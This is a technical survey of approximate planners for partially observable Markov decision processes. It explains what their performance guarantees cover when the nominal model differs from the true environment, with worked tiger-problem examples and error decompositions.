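# Performance guarantees of approximate planners when the model is wrong

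## Planning with hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that must act repeatedly without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The agent receives noisy observations, keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and picks actions that earn reward, gather information, or do both. The model originated in control theory in the 1960s, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it widely after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out its theory in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Engineers now use POMDPs for robot navigation, collision avoidance, medical treatment planning and spoken dialogue systems.

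Finding the exact best plan for a POMDP is infeasible for all but small problems, so practical systems rely on approximate planners, which look for a good plan in the time available. Many of these planners come with a proof that the plan is close to the best possible for the POMDP they are given. In most applications that POMDP is partly guesswork, because designers learn the probabilities from data, simplify the physics, and make assumptions about the people involved. Even a correct proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the plan is close to the best possible for the real problem.

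### States, beliefs, policies and values

Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by six components:

- a finite set $S$ of states of the world;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward;
- a finite set $\Omega$ of observations;
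- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent never sees $s$. It keeps a *belief* $b$, a probability distribution over $S$, and after each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result to sum to 1. If the model is correct, the belief contains all the information in the history about the current state, so the agent needs to store only its belief.

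A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each belief or history. Its *value* is the expected sum of the rewards it earns, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{M}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $b_0$ is the agent's initial belief and $r_t$ is the reward it earns at step $t$. Discounting keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. The discounted value also equals the total undiscounted reward the agent would expect if the run ended after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, such a run would last 20 steps on average.

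The subscript $M$ names the model or environment in which the expectation is taken. The *nominal model*, $\hat M$, is the one the planner receives and treats as true. The *true environment*, $M$, is the process that produces states, observations and rewards. The subscript matters because the same policy has different values in $\hat M$ and $M$.

Kaelbling and colleagues plan from "a complete and correct model" and do not cover how to acquire it. A planner scores a belief by averaging the rewards of the states it covers, so an agent can seem to earn reward just by believing that it is in a good state. They point out that the averaging is legitimate because a correct model makes the belief equal to the true probabilities of the states. If the transition or observation probabilities are wrong, the agent mispredicts what its actions will do and also misjudges its current state.

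A wrong starting belief is often a milder fault. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review conditions for *filter stability*, under which incoming observations gradually correct such a belief. In one result, the expected gap between the wrong belief and the right one shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. But the agent in that result updates its belief with the right transition and observation probabilities.

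### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the theory with a problem that has since become a standard small benchmark. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives +10. The agent may also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

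Let $b$ be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so when the agent hears it on the left the update reduces to

$$b' = \frac{0.85\,b}{0.85\,b + 0.15\,(1-b)}$$

One such sound raises the belief from $b = 0.5$ to 0.85, and a second raises it to $0.7225/0.745$, or about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5, because opposite sounds cancel. The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

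If the agent has one action left and is right about the safe door with probability $p$, opening that door earns $10p - 100(1-p)$ on average. This beats the $-1$ for listening only when $p$ exceeds 0.90. Opening after one sound, when $p$ is 0.85, loses 6.5 on average, while opening after two matching sounds, when $p$ is about 0.97, gains about 6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal plan for an agent that goes on indefinitely is similarly to keep listening until one door has two more sounds than the other, then open the door with fewer.

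The value of this plan takes three equations. Write $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the value when the lead is zero, one or two. After a first sound, the next one agrees with it with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. So

$$V_0 = -1 + \gamma V_1, \qquad V_1 = -1 + \gamma\,(0.745\,V_2 + 0.255\,V_0), \qquad V_2 = 6.68 + \gamma V_0$$

and with $\gamma = 0.95$ the solution is $V_0 \approx 19.4$. Other plans do worse. An agent that held out for a lead of three would earn about 16.3, because the extra listening delays every payoff. An agent that opened after a single sound would earn about $-74$, far below the $-20$ it could have had by listening forever and never touching a door.

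### Why planners approximate

The tiger problem has only two states, and exact methods solve it easily, but planning with hidden states is much harder in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that it is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, which most theorists believe require exponential time. They also showed that an efficient program for carrying out an optimal policy most likely does not exist, even if the designer can do any amount of computation beforehand.

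*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy earns more than a given threshold. The result holds for discounted, undiscounted and average reward. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the intuition. There are finitely many states but infinitely many distributions over them, so a search may have to go through infinitely many plans before it can tell whether a solution exists.

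Discounted POMDPs can be approximated despite undecidability. Distant rewards count for so little under discounting that a long enough finite plan comes as close to the optimum as desired, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. Boutilier and colleagues therefore overstated the difficulty when they wrote that even near-optimal solutions were undecidable in this case. Comparing the optimal value exactly with a threshold remains undecidable, because the answer can depend on an arbitrarily small difference. Without discounting, no algorithm can approximate, for every POMDP, the highest probability of eventually reaching a target state, even to within one third.

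A horizon that is long enough can still be too long to search exhaustively. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards of magnitude at most 100, a planner must look 149 steps ahead to guarantee that the discounted rewards it ignores total less than 1. The tree of possible futures branches on every action and observation at each step, so with the tiger problem's three actions and two observations, a tree of that depth has about $10^{116}$ paths. Exact algorithms avoid listing them all by exploiting the shape of the value function, which makes the tiger problem easy. But Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact method became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations.

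Approximate planners can handle much larger problems. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, report good results on problems with up to $10^{56}$ states, using a planner that searches only a random sample of possible futures. But Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several kinds of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed distance of the best, unless complexity classes that theorists think are distinct turn out to be the same. A planner with a guarantee must therefore either run extremely slowly on bad cases or accept only problems that meet certain conditions.

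### Three sources of loss

Suppose that a planner takes the nominal model $\hat M$ and returns a policy $\pi$, which the agent then follows in the true environment $M$. The loss that matters in practice is the gap between the best possible value in $M$ and the value of $\pi$ in $M$. Adding and subtracting two values measured in the nominal model splits this gap into three parts:

$$V^{*}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{M} = \left(V^{*}_{M} - V^{*}_{\hat M}\right) + \left(V^{*}_{\hat M} - V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\right) + \left(V^{\pi}_{\hat M} - V^{\pi}_{M}\right)$$

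*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) uses this decomposition to analyse an agent that learns its model as it goes. The middle term is the *planning error*, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy when both are measured in the nominal model. In the tiger problem, waiting for a lead of three has a planning error of about 3.1. The first and last terms come from *model error*, the distance between the nominal model and the true environment. The first is the difference in the best attainable value between the two, and the last is the difference in the value of the policy in use.

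More computation reduces planning error but not model error. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) separates the two errors in the same way for a simpler kind of decision, in which a program draws $m$ simulated outcomes from a learned distribution and chooses the action that does best on average. The error from using only $m$ outcomes falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, while the error from learning the wrong distribution does not depend on $m$.

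Model error has two causes, which call for different remedies. *Estimation error* comes from having too little data. If an engineer tests the agent's hearing 100 times with the tiger's position known, the estimated accuracy will typically differ from the true accuracy of 0.85 by about 0.036. With 10,000 tests, the typical difference falls to about 0.0036. *Misspecification* means that no model the agent considers matches the true environment, so no amount of data removes all of the error.

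Suppose that in 15 percent of rounds an echo makes the tiger's voice come from the wrong side for the whole round. Any single sound is still right with probability 0.85, and the engineer's tests, each made in a fresh round, can confirm that figure to any precision. But a second sound in the same round adds no information, because it always matches the first. If every model the agent considers treats sounds as independent, the agent hears two matching sounds, forms a belief of 0.97 and opens a door, when the real probability is still 0.85. At $\gamma = 0.95$ its policy earns about $-54.8$ in this environment, while the best available policy, which never opens a door, earns $-20$. In the decomposition, the loss of 34.8 is the sum of $-39.4$, 0 and 74.2, where the zero is the planning error, since the agent plans perfectly for the model it has.

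Designers can include some uncertainty about the model in the POMDP itself. If the environment might be any of several candidates, the correct candidate becomes a fixed, hidden part of the state, and the agent learns it through ordinary belief updates. Fijalkow and colleagues discuss models of this kind. This approach turns estimation into planning, but it requires *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the candidates. The parameter-learning analysis in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* depends on a similar assumption, since it measures model error as the gap between the estimated and true parameters. The room with the echo violates this assumption because no setting of the accuracy parameter is the true one.

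### A principal as part of the hidden state

Many agents act on behalf of a *principal*, a person or group whose goals the agent cannot observe directly. A standard POMDP can model this. Each state is a pair $(x,g)$, where $x$ describes the physical situation and $g$ is the principal's goal. The reward depends on $g$, and the agent's observations include what the principal says and does. Dialogue systems have long used this approach, treating the user's intent as the hidden state and the speech recogniser's output as a noisy observation of it.

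To update its belief about $g$, the agent needs the probability of each piece of behaviour under each goal. That part of the observation function is the *human model*, the agent's assumption about how a principal's goals produce the principal's behaviour. If the agent observes behaviour $c$ in situation $x$, and the goal stays fixed, then

$$b'(g) \propto \Pr(c \mid x,g)\,b(g)$$

Suppose an assistant must find out which of two files a user wants deleted. If its human model assumes that users name the right file 85 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, then two matching requests raise its belief to 0.97, as in the tiger problem. But a user who has mixed up the names will make the same mistake twice, so the errors are not independent, as with the echo. An error in the human model also has wider effects than an error about a door, because the agent uses the human model to work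 out what is worth doing. Work on assistance games, in which the agent and principal share a reward that only the principal knows, starts from this setup.

### The form of a planning guarantee

A *planning guarantee* is a proved upper limit on the planning error. Kaelbling and colleagues quote a simple one for value iteration, a method that computes the optimal value for one step, then two, and so on. If two successive value functions differ by less than $\delta$ everywhere, then acting on the latest one loses at most $2\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with acting optimally. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.38. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) presents a planner with error at most $2H^2\eta$ for a restricted class of POMDPs, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\eta$ is a parameter the user can set.

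Both limits contain only the discount factor or the horizon and a tolerance that the user controls. Neither contains a term for the distance between $\hat M$ and $M$, because the proofs take place entirely inside $\hat M$. In general form, a planning guarantee states that

$$V^{*}_{\hat M}(b_0) - V^{\pi}_{\hat M}(b_0) \le \varepsilon$$

or in words: if the model is right, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$. Someone who has to decide whether to deploy the agent needs a limit on $V^{*}_{M}(b_0) - V^{\pi}_{M}(b_0)$ instead. What, if anything, does the first inequality imply about the second quantity when $\hat M$ is wrong?

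## What approximate planners guarantee about the model they are given

What an approximate planner guarantees depends partly on where $\varepsilon$ comes from. A *limit guarantee* means only that the planning error goes to zero as the planner runs longer, with no useful figure for how long is enough. A *probabilistic guarantee* gives a number of random samples that keeps the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, each run has at most a one in twenty chance of producing a plan that fails to meet this error bound. This probability concerns the planner's own random draws, not whether the model is right. A *computed guarantee* is an error bound that the planner calculates for the specific problem, usually by finding lower and upper bounds on the optimal value.

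### Point-based planners

The expected reward of a fixed plan, which specifies what to do after each observation, is the average of its expected rewards from each state, weighted by the belief. A planner can therefore store the plan's value as an *α-vector*, a list with one number per state. The optimal value at a belief is the highest value that any vector gives there. Exact methods keep every vector that is best at some belief, and their number grows very rapidly. Point-based planners keep only the vectors that are best at some belief in a chosen set.

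Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI) in 2003. It starts from a set $B$ that contains the initial belief and alternates two steps:

1. For each belief in $B$, find the best action and follow-up plans, given the vectors found so far, and store the resulting vector. Repeat until the values settle.
2. From each belief in $B$, simulate every action once, and add the resulting belief that lies farthest from $B$.

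The error limit depends on how densely $B$ covers the reachable beliefs, which are those the agent could hold after some sequence of actions and observations. Let $\delta_B$ be the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) from any reachable belief to its nearest neighbour in $B$. Then for every horizon $n$

$$\left\| V^{B}_{n} - V^{*}_{n} \right\|_\infty \le \frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

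One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from a single round of updates. The values of two plans can differ by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, so using one belief's best vector at a neighbouring belief lowers the value there by at most that bound times the distance between the two beliefs. The other factor appears because each round adds a new error of up to this size to the discounted errors of earlier rounds.

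The tiger problem shows that this limit can be far larger than the actual error. The optimal plan visits only five beliefs, in which the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97. PBVI with those five beliefs finds the optimal value of 19.4 exactly. But beliefs closer to certainty are also reachable, and they lie up to 0.06 from the nearest of the five. With rewards between −100 and 10 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the limit is about 2,660, even though the values of any two reward sequences can differ by at most 2,200. Using fifteen beliefs, enough to cover cases where the tiger has been heard up to seven more times on one side than the other, lowers the limit to about 0.5.

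Smith and Simmons's heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), published in 2004, replaces the density with a quantity the planner can compute, the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value at each belief. The lower bound is the value of the best plan found so far. The upper bound starts from the value of an easier problem, such as one in which the agent sees the state, and interpolates between stored points. HSVI works forward from the initial belief, at each step taking the action with the highest upper bound and then the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap. When it reaches a belief where the gap is small enough, it works back along the path and tightens both bounds. It stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy it returns has a planning error of at most $\varepsilon$.

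In the tiger problem, the lower bound can start at −20, the value of listening forever. The upper bound starts at 200, what an agent would earn if it always knew the tiger's position. Repeated walks narrow the interval around 19.4.

SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee introduced in 2008, uses the same pair of bounds but concentrates on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. No optimal policy takes an action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound at the same belief, so SARSOP discards that action and everything that follows from it. In tests by Ye and colleagues, SARSOP handled a rover problem with 247,808 states but ran out of memory on a version with 7.4 million.

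Such planners can run far faster than worst-case complexity results suggest. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (2007), Hsu, Lee and Rong offered an explanation based on the *covering number*, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain a set of beliefs. They proved that a planner can find an approximately optimal solution in time polynomial in the covering number of the reachable beliefs, with a radius that shrinks as the required accuracy increases. The tiger problem's reachable beliefs fit into five balls of radius 0.061. Covering numbers also tend to be small when the agent sees some state variables directly or when the belief rarely spreads over many states.

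If only the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy have a small covering number, finding a good approximation is still NP-hard. A suitable set of points covering those beliefs makes the problem solvable in polynomial time again, but a planner doesn't have such a set in advance. SARSOP searches for one by trial and error, and its computed gap shows whether it has succeeded.

That gap is a strong guarantee about the nominal model, but it cannot reveal errors in that model. In the room with the echo, where repeated sounds carry no new information, HSVI's bounds would still converge around 19.4, but the agent would earn −54.8.

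The gap can also be small at the initial belief but large at other beliefs. A belief that the nominal model reaches with probability 0.001 adds at most a thousandth of its own gap to the gap at the initial belief, so HSVI can reasonably stop with that belief almost unexplored. If the true environment reaches that belief often, the agent will often follow a part of the policy that the planner never worked out properly.

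### Searching a tree of possible futures

Point-based planners usually compute a policy before the agent acts. Online planners search forward from the current belief, carry out one action, update the belief with the observation received, and search again. This avoids planning for beliefs that never come up, but each search must fit in the time between two actions, often a second or less.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng devised sparse sampling for problems with visible states, and the method carries over to POMDPs if beliefs replace states. From the current belief, the planner simulates every action $C$ times. It repeats this from each resulting belief, down to depth $D$. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the simulated outcomes of each action and choosing the best action at each belief.

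The required number of samples per action, $C$, doesn't depend on the number of states, because the accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples and the range of the values, not the number of possible outcomes. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the computation grows exponentially with the horizon $D$, since the tree contains on the order of $(|A|C)^D$ beliefs. With three actions, ten samples per action and ten steps, that is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ beliefs.

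POMCP, published by Silver and Veness in 2010, avoids building the whole tree. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the current belief and runs as follows:

1. At a history the tree already contains, choose the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often.
2. Simulate the action and follow the branch for the observation that results.
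3. On reaching a new history, add it to the tree and estimate its value by following a simple default policy.
4. Update the averages along the path.

POMCP runs most of its simulations on promising branches. For POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations, Silver and Veness argued that its estimates converge to the optimal values, because POMCP amounts to running UCT, an established search method, on histories. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and convergence can take extraordinarily long. Ye and colleagues cite a worst-case running time for UCT that is a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\ldots\exp(1)\ldots))$.

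Ye and colleagues built a small problem to show that this matters in practice. A person in the dark starts at one end of a bridge with ten positions. Each step forward or back has a reward of −1, and calling for rescue has a reward of −20 minus the distance already covered. The best plan is to keep walking, which has a value of −7.40. With a second of computation per step, POMCP scored −20, the reward for calling for rescue at the start. Its default policy was to call for rescue at once, and each step forward lowers the reward for calling. Walking would have looked worthwhile only after POMCP had simulated most of the crossing, and its early averages steered the search away from doing so. Yet a computer could check every sequence of up to ten actions, since there are fewer than 177,147.

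### DESPOT and small policies

Ye and colleagues' planner, DESPOT, samples $K$ *scenarios* before the search begins. Each scenario has a starting state and a stream of random numbers that determines every later chance event, so a sequence of actions has only one outcome in it. The search tree contains only the observations that occur in some scenario, so its size is of order $|A|^D K$. With three actions, ten steps and 500 scenarios, that is about 30 million beliefs.

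A plan that does well in 500 sampled scenarios may do so only because it fits chance features of that sample. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the plan's size $|\pi|$, the number of decision points in its tree. Ye and colleagues tested this with an adventurer who can either drive over rough ground towards a treasure, risking damage to the vehicle at every move, or stay put, which is the best choice. When the treasure sensor had 50 possible readings, the scenarios split into groups too small to show the risk reliably, and about half of the searches without the penalty produced plans to drive. The average reward was −6.06 without the penalty and 0, the optimum, with it.

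The guarantee compares DESPOT's plan $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$. After shifting the rewards so that none is negative, for any $\alpha$ and $\tau$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\tau$,

$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\Bigl[V^{\pi} - G\,(\gamma^{D}+s)\Bigr] - \frac{G\,c}{\alpha(1+\alpha)K}$$

Both values refer to the nominal model at the current belief, and $G = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest value any policy could have. The term $\gamma^D$ comes from stopping at depth $D$, and $s = \sqrt{2\ln(2/\tau)/K}$ comes from estimating the value of $\pi$ with $K$ scenarios. The last term comes from comparing many plans on the same sample, with $c = |\pi|\ln(KD|A||Z|) + \ln(8/\tau)$, where $|Z|$ is the number of observations. If some small policy is nearly optimal, on the order of $|\pi|\ln(|\pi||A||Z|)$ scenarios are enough for a near-optimal plan, but the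 number can grow exponentially if every good policy is large.

The constants omitted by "of order" are large. On the bridge, the best plan has ten decision points, and Ye and colleagues used $K=500$, $D=90$ and $\gamma=0.95$. With $\tau=0.05$, the right-hand side is negative for every choice of $\alpha$. Since no policy can have a negative value after the shift, the inequality guarantees nothing here, even though DESPOT found the optimal plan. With 50,000 scenarios and $\alpha=0.05$, it guarantees that the plan is worth at least 90 percent of the best value, minus about 8 percent of the largest value any policy could have.

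The benchmark runs also depart from the conditions of the proof. The theorem sets the penalty by a formula, but Ye and colleagues tuned it on separate training runs and chose zero for four of their seven problems. In one problem, DESPOT used a default policy that chooses actions based on the most common state among the scenarios, which breaks the theorem's requirement that the policy's results in different scenarios be independent. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the gain from a better default policy to outweigh the loss of the guarantee.

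For large problems, DESPOT builds only part of its tree and, like HSVI, tracks the gap between a lower and an upper bound. When time runs out, the plan is within that gap of the best penalised plan, plus any error in the initial upper bound. HSVI's gap limits the error in the nominal model itself, but DESPOT's bounds refer to the sampled scenarios, so a gap of zero shows only that the search has found the best penalised plan for those 500 scenarios. The probabilistic guarantee covers how well that plan does in the nominal model.

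### Planning with particles

POMCP and DESPOT represent each belief in the search tree as a set of simulated states, called *particles*, and keep a particle on a branch only if it produced that branch's observation. With a continuous sensor, two simulations almost never produce the same reading. Each branch then holds a single particle, and the planner proceeds as if one reading had revealed the state. POMCP's convergence result does not hold in such problems.

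The usual remedy is to keep all the particles and weight them. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, proved how good this approximation is. To simulate one action from a set of $C$ weighted particles, their method

1. picks one particle at random, in proportion to its weight, and simulates an observation from it;
2. moves every particle forward with the transition model;
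3. multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that observation in the particle's new state.

The result is a new weighted set of particles. If a planner treats the whole set as a visible state, the POMDP becomes an ordinary decision problem, and any sampling planner for such problems can solve it. Lim and colleagues proved that with enough particles, the optimal value of each action in the new problem is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of its value in the POMDP. The failure probability falls as $C^D e^{-tC}$, where $t$ depends on the problem and the accuracy required.

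In one benchmark with continuous observations and a second of planning per step, their planner Sparse-PFT scored 58.9 on average, against −14.9 for POMCP.

The theorem requires a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and a run that ends within $D$ steps. The planner must also be able to simulate the model and calculate the probability density of any observation in any state. The bound doesn't contain the number of states or observations, but both can affect it indirectly through another condition. For some constant $d_\infty$, any sequence of observations must be at most $d_\infty$ times as likely along one sequence of states as it is on average. If a sensor identifies which of $N$ equally likely states is the true one, this ratio is $N$. The number of particles sufficient for the guarantee includes a term that grows with the square of the ratio, so more precise sensors raise that number.

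The sufficient number of particles is also very large. For a tiger problem that ends after ten steps, the formula Lim and colleagues use gives about $10^{14}$ particles to estimate each action's value to within 1 with probability 0.95. They found that modest numbers often work well in practice, but their theorem doesn't cover such runs.

These results concern a single decision. If an agent picks its actions from estimates that are off by at most $\varepsilon$, its loss over a whole run can reach $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 40 times $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.95$. Lim and colleagues extended their guarantee to whole runs in which the agent replans after every observation, with the added condition that an exact Bayesian updater turns each real observation into the next belief.

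The condition is easy to overlook because the agent now has two belief calculations. The planner uses particles to simulate possible futures, and the theorem accounts for their errors. But the theorem assumes that the updater, which processes what actually happened, is exact. In their own experiments, Lim and colleagues used another particle filter as the updater, with extra particles to keep the likely states represented, since a filter can lose the true state altogether. With a learned model, even unlimited computation would not make the updater exact, because it would apply Bayes' rule to the wrong probabilities.

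A planner can also converge to something other than the optimum. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for robot problems that need up to 3,000 steps of lookahead. It penalises policies for straying from a given *reference policy*, so it doesn't have to compare every action at every belief. It is guaranteed to converge to the best value after the penalty, but Liang and colleagues note that the corresponding policy may differ from the optimal one. With finitely many actions, if the reference policy always gives the optimal action at least probability $p$, the loss is at most $\ln(1/p)/(\eta(1-\gamma))$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For $p=0.01$, $\eta=10$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this bound is 9.2, and more computation doesn't reduce it.

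### Simplifying a model on purpose

A detailed model can be too slow to plan with. For example, a neural network that predicts camera images may take too long to run thousands of times per decision. *Simplification* replaces part of the model with something faster to compute and bounds the resulting loss relative to the original, so the planner has a guarantee even though the model it uses is known to be wrong.

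Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, replaced a costly observation model $p$ with a cheap one $q$. At each state $x$ they measured the L1 distance between the two:

$$\Delta(x) = \int \left| p(z \mid x) - q(z \mid x) \right| dz$$

If $p$ gave the tiger's listener an accuracy of 0.85 and $q$ gave 0.80, the distance would be $0.05+0.05=0.10$. They then proved that for any policy over $L$ steps, the values under the two models satisfy

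$$\left| V^{\pi}_{p} - V^{\pi}_{q} \right| \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} V^{\max}_i\, \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\Delta(x_i)\right]$$

where $V^{\max}_i$ is the largest discounted reward still obtainable from step $i$ on. A discrepancy early in the run costs more because it can affect everything that follows. The distance also varies from state to state, so a policy that keeps to places where the cheap model is accurate has a tighter limit.

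Most of the computation happens before the agent acts, when the designer samples states, estimates $\Delta$ at each one with both models, and stores the results. During planning, the agent estimates how likely its policy is to visit the neighbourhood of each stored state and adds up the corresponding distances, without running the computationally demanding model. The final guarantee is probabilistic because the planner estimates the sum from samples.

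Lev-Yehudi and colleagues use a simplified model only for planning, and the agent still updates its belief with the original model between decisions. Their bound therefore doesn't cover an agent that must also interpret its real observations with the simplified model.

Another approach simplifies the plan and keeps the probabilities unchanged. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) bounds the value of each first action by changing what the agent will know later. For the lower bound, the agent ignores its observations at selected points in the tree, which can't raise the optimal value. For the upper bound, the agent sees the true state at those points, which can't lower that value. Both calculations avoid branching on observations at those points.

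Applied to the tiger problem at $b=0.5$, with the change made at every later step, this reasoning bounds the value of listening first between −20 and 189, and of opening a door first between −64 and 145. The intervals overlap, so they don't show which action is better. The planner then restores normal observations at some points and recalculates the bounds. With all of them restored, listening is worth 19.4 and opening a door −26.6, but the planner can stop as soon as the lower bound of one action exceeds the upper bound of the other. That action is then certain to be the best first action in the original POMDP. In large problems, the planner has to estimate the bounds from particles, so the action is the best only with high probability.

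Kong and Indelman use similar bounds to decide when an agent can carry out several actions without replanning. Their conditions ensure that replanning with the original POMDP would have led to the same actions. However, an unexpected observation is often the first sign that the model is wrong, and an agent that skips replanning won't respond to it until the sequence of actions ends.

A simplified model can give a useful bound on average value without giving one on rare disasters. Pariente and Indelman (2024), in *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*, studied agents that minimise the average cost of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5 percent. Their bound depends on the sum, over the run, of the expected L1 distances between the original and simplified models' predictions of the next belief. If that sum reaches 0.05, the upper bound on the cost is the largest cost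 possible. A discrepancy that small would usually change an average over all outcomes very little, but it could account for the entire worst 5 percent. Their later paper, *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), uses bounds of this type to discard actions that can't be optimal in the original model.

All of these results depend on access to the original model. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues can calculate $\Delta$ because $p$ gives them the probability of any observation in any state. Nobody can look up these probabilities for the true environment. An engineer can estimate them from data, but then the guarantee depends on the quality of the estimates, as it also does for planners that act on a short window of recent observations with a learned model.

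### The planners compared

In the table, $M$ is the true environment and $\hat M$ is the nominal model, as before. The last column lists the conditions for each guarantee, starting with the model that the proof treats as exact.

| Planner | Promise | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBVI | Certain limit on value error, proportional to the largest gap between sampled and reachable beliefs | Number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of states | $\hat M$ is exact; the user knows how densely the sample covers the reachable beliefs |
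| HSVI, SARSOP | Computed limit: the gap between two bounds at the initial belief | Exponential in the horizon at worst; often moderate if few balls cover the relevant beliefs | $\hat M$ and the initial belief are exact; both starting bounds are valid |
| Sparse sampling | Probabilistic limit on the error of each decision | Order $(\lvert A\rvert C)^D$, whatever the number of states | $\hat M$ is exact as a simulator; rewards are bounded |
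| POMCP | Limit only: converges to the optimal action | Tower of exponentials at worst | $\hat M$ is exact as a simulator; observations are discrete |
| DESPOT | Probabilistic limit relative to any small policy; computed gap on the sampled scenarios | Order $\lvert A\rvert^D K$ for the full tree | $\hat M$ is exact as a simulator; a small near-optimal policy exists; the penalty follows the formula |
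| Particle-belief planning | Probabilistic limit on value error, extended to whole runs | $C$ times the cost of simulating single states; very sensitive to the horizon | $\hat M$ is exact, including observation densities; $d_\infty$ is finite; for whole runs, belief updates are exact in $M$ |
| Reference-based planning | Convergence to the best penalised value | Depends on the number of sampled actions, not the number available | $\hat M$ is exact; the reference policy can take every action |
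| Simplified observation model | Probabilistic limit on the loss relative to the original model | Offline comparison of the two models, then planning with the cheap one | The original model is exact, available for comparison, and used for real belief updates |
| Open-loop simplification | Same first action as the original POMDP once the bounds separate | Falls with the number of observation branches removed | The original model is exact; sampled bounds hold only with high probability |

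## Calculating what a wrong model can cost

The loss in the true environment $M$ decomposes into three parts. A planning guarantee for the nominal model $\hat M$ bounds only the middle part, the planning error, by $\varepsilon$. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* calls the first and third parts the optimal-value model error and the fixed-policy model error.

The optimal-value part is awkward to bound because it compares the best policies of two different models. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in $M$. In $\hat M$ it can do no better than the best policy there, so $V^{*}_{\hat M} \ge V^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}$. Putting the smaller value in place of the larger one gives

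$$V^{*}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{M} \le \varepsilon + \left(V^{\pi^*}_{M} - V^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}\right) + \left(V^{\pi}_{\hat M} - V^{\pi}_{M}\right)$$

Each bracket now compares a single policy's value in the two models. The bracket for $\pi^*$ is how much the nominal model undervalues the best policy, and the bracket for $\pi$ is how much it overvalues the chosen policy. If the nominal model overvalues every policy by 5, the brackets are −5 and 5, so the errors cancel and add nothing to the loss. A general bound can't assume that the errors cancel. If the two models' values differ by at most $\Delta$ for every policy, the loss is at most $\varepsilon + 2\Delta$.

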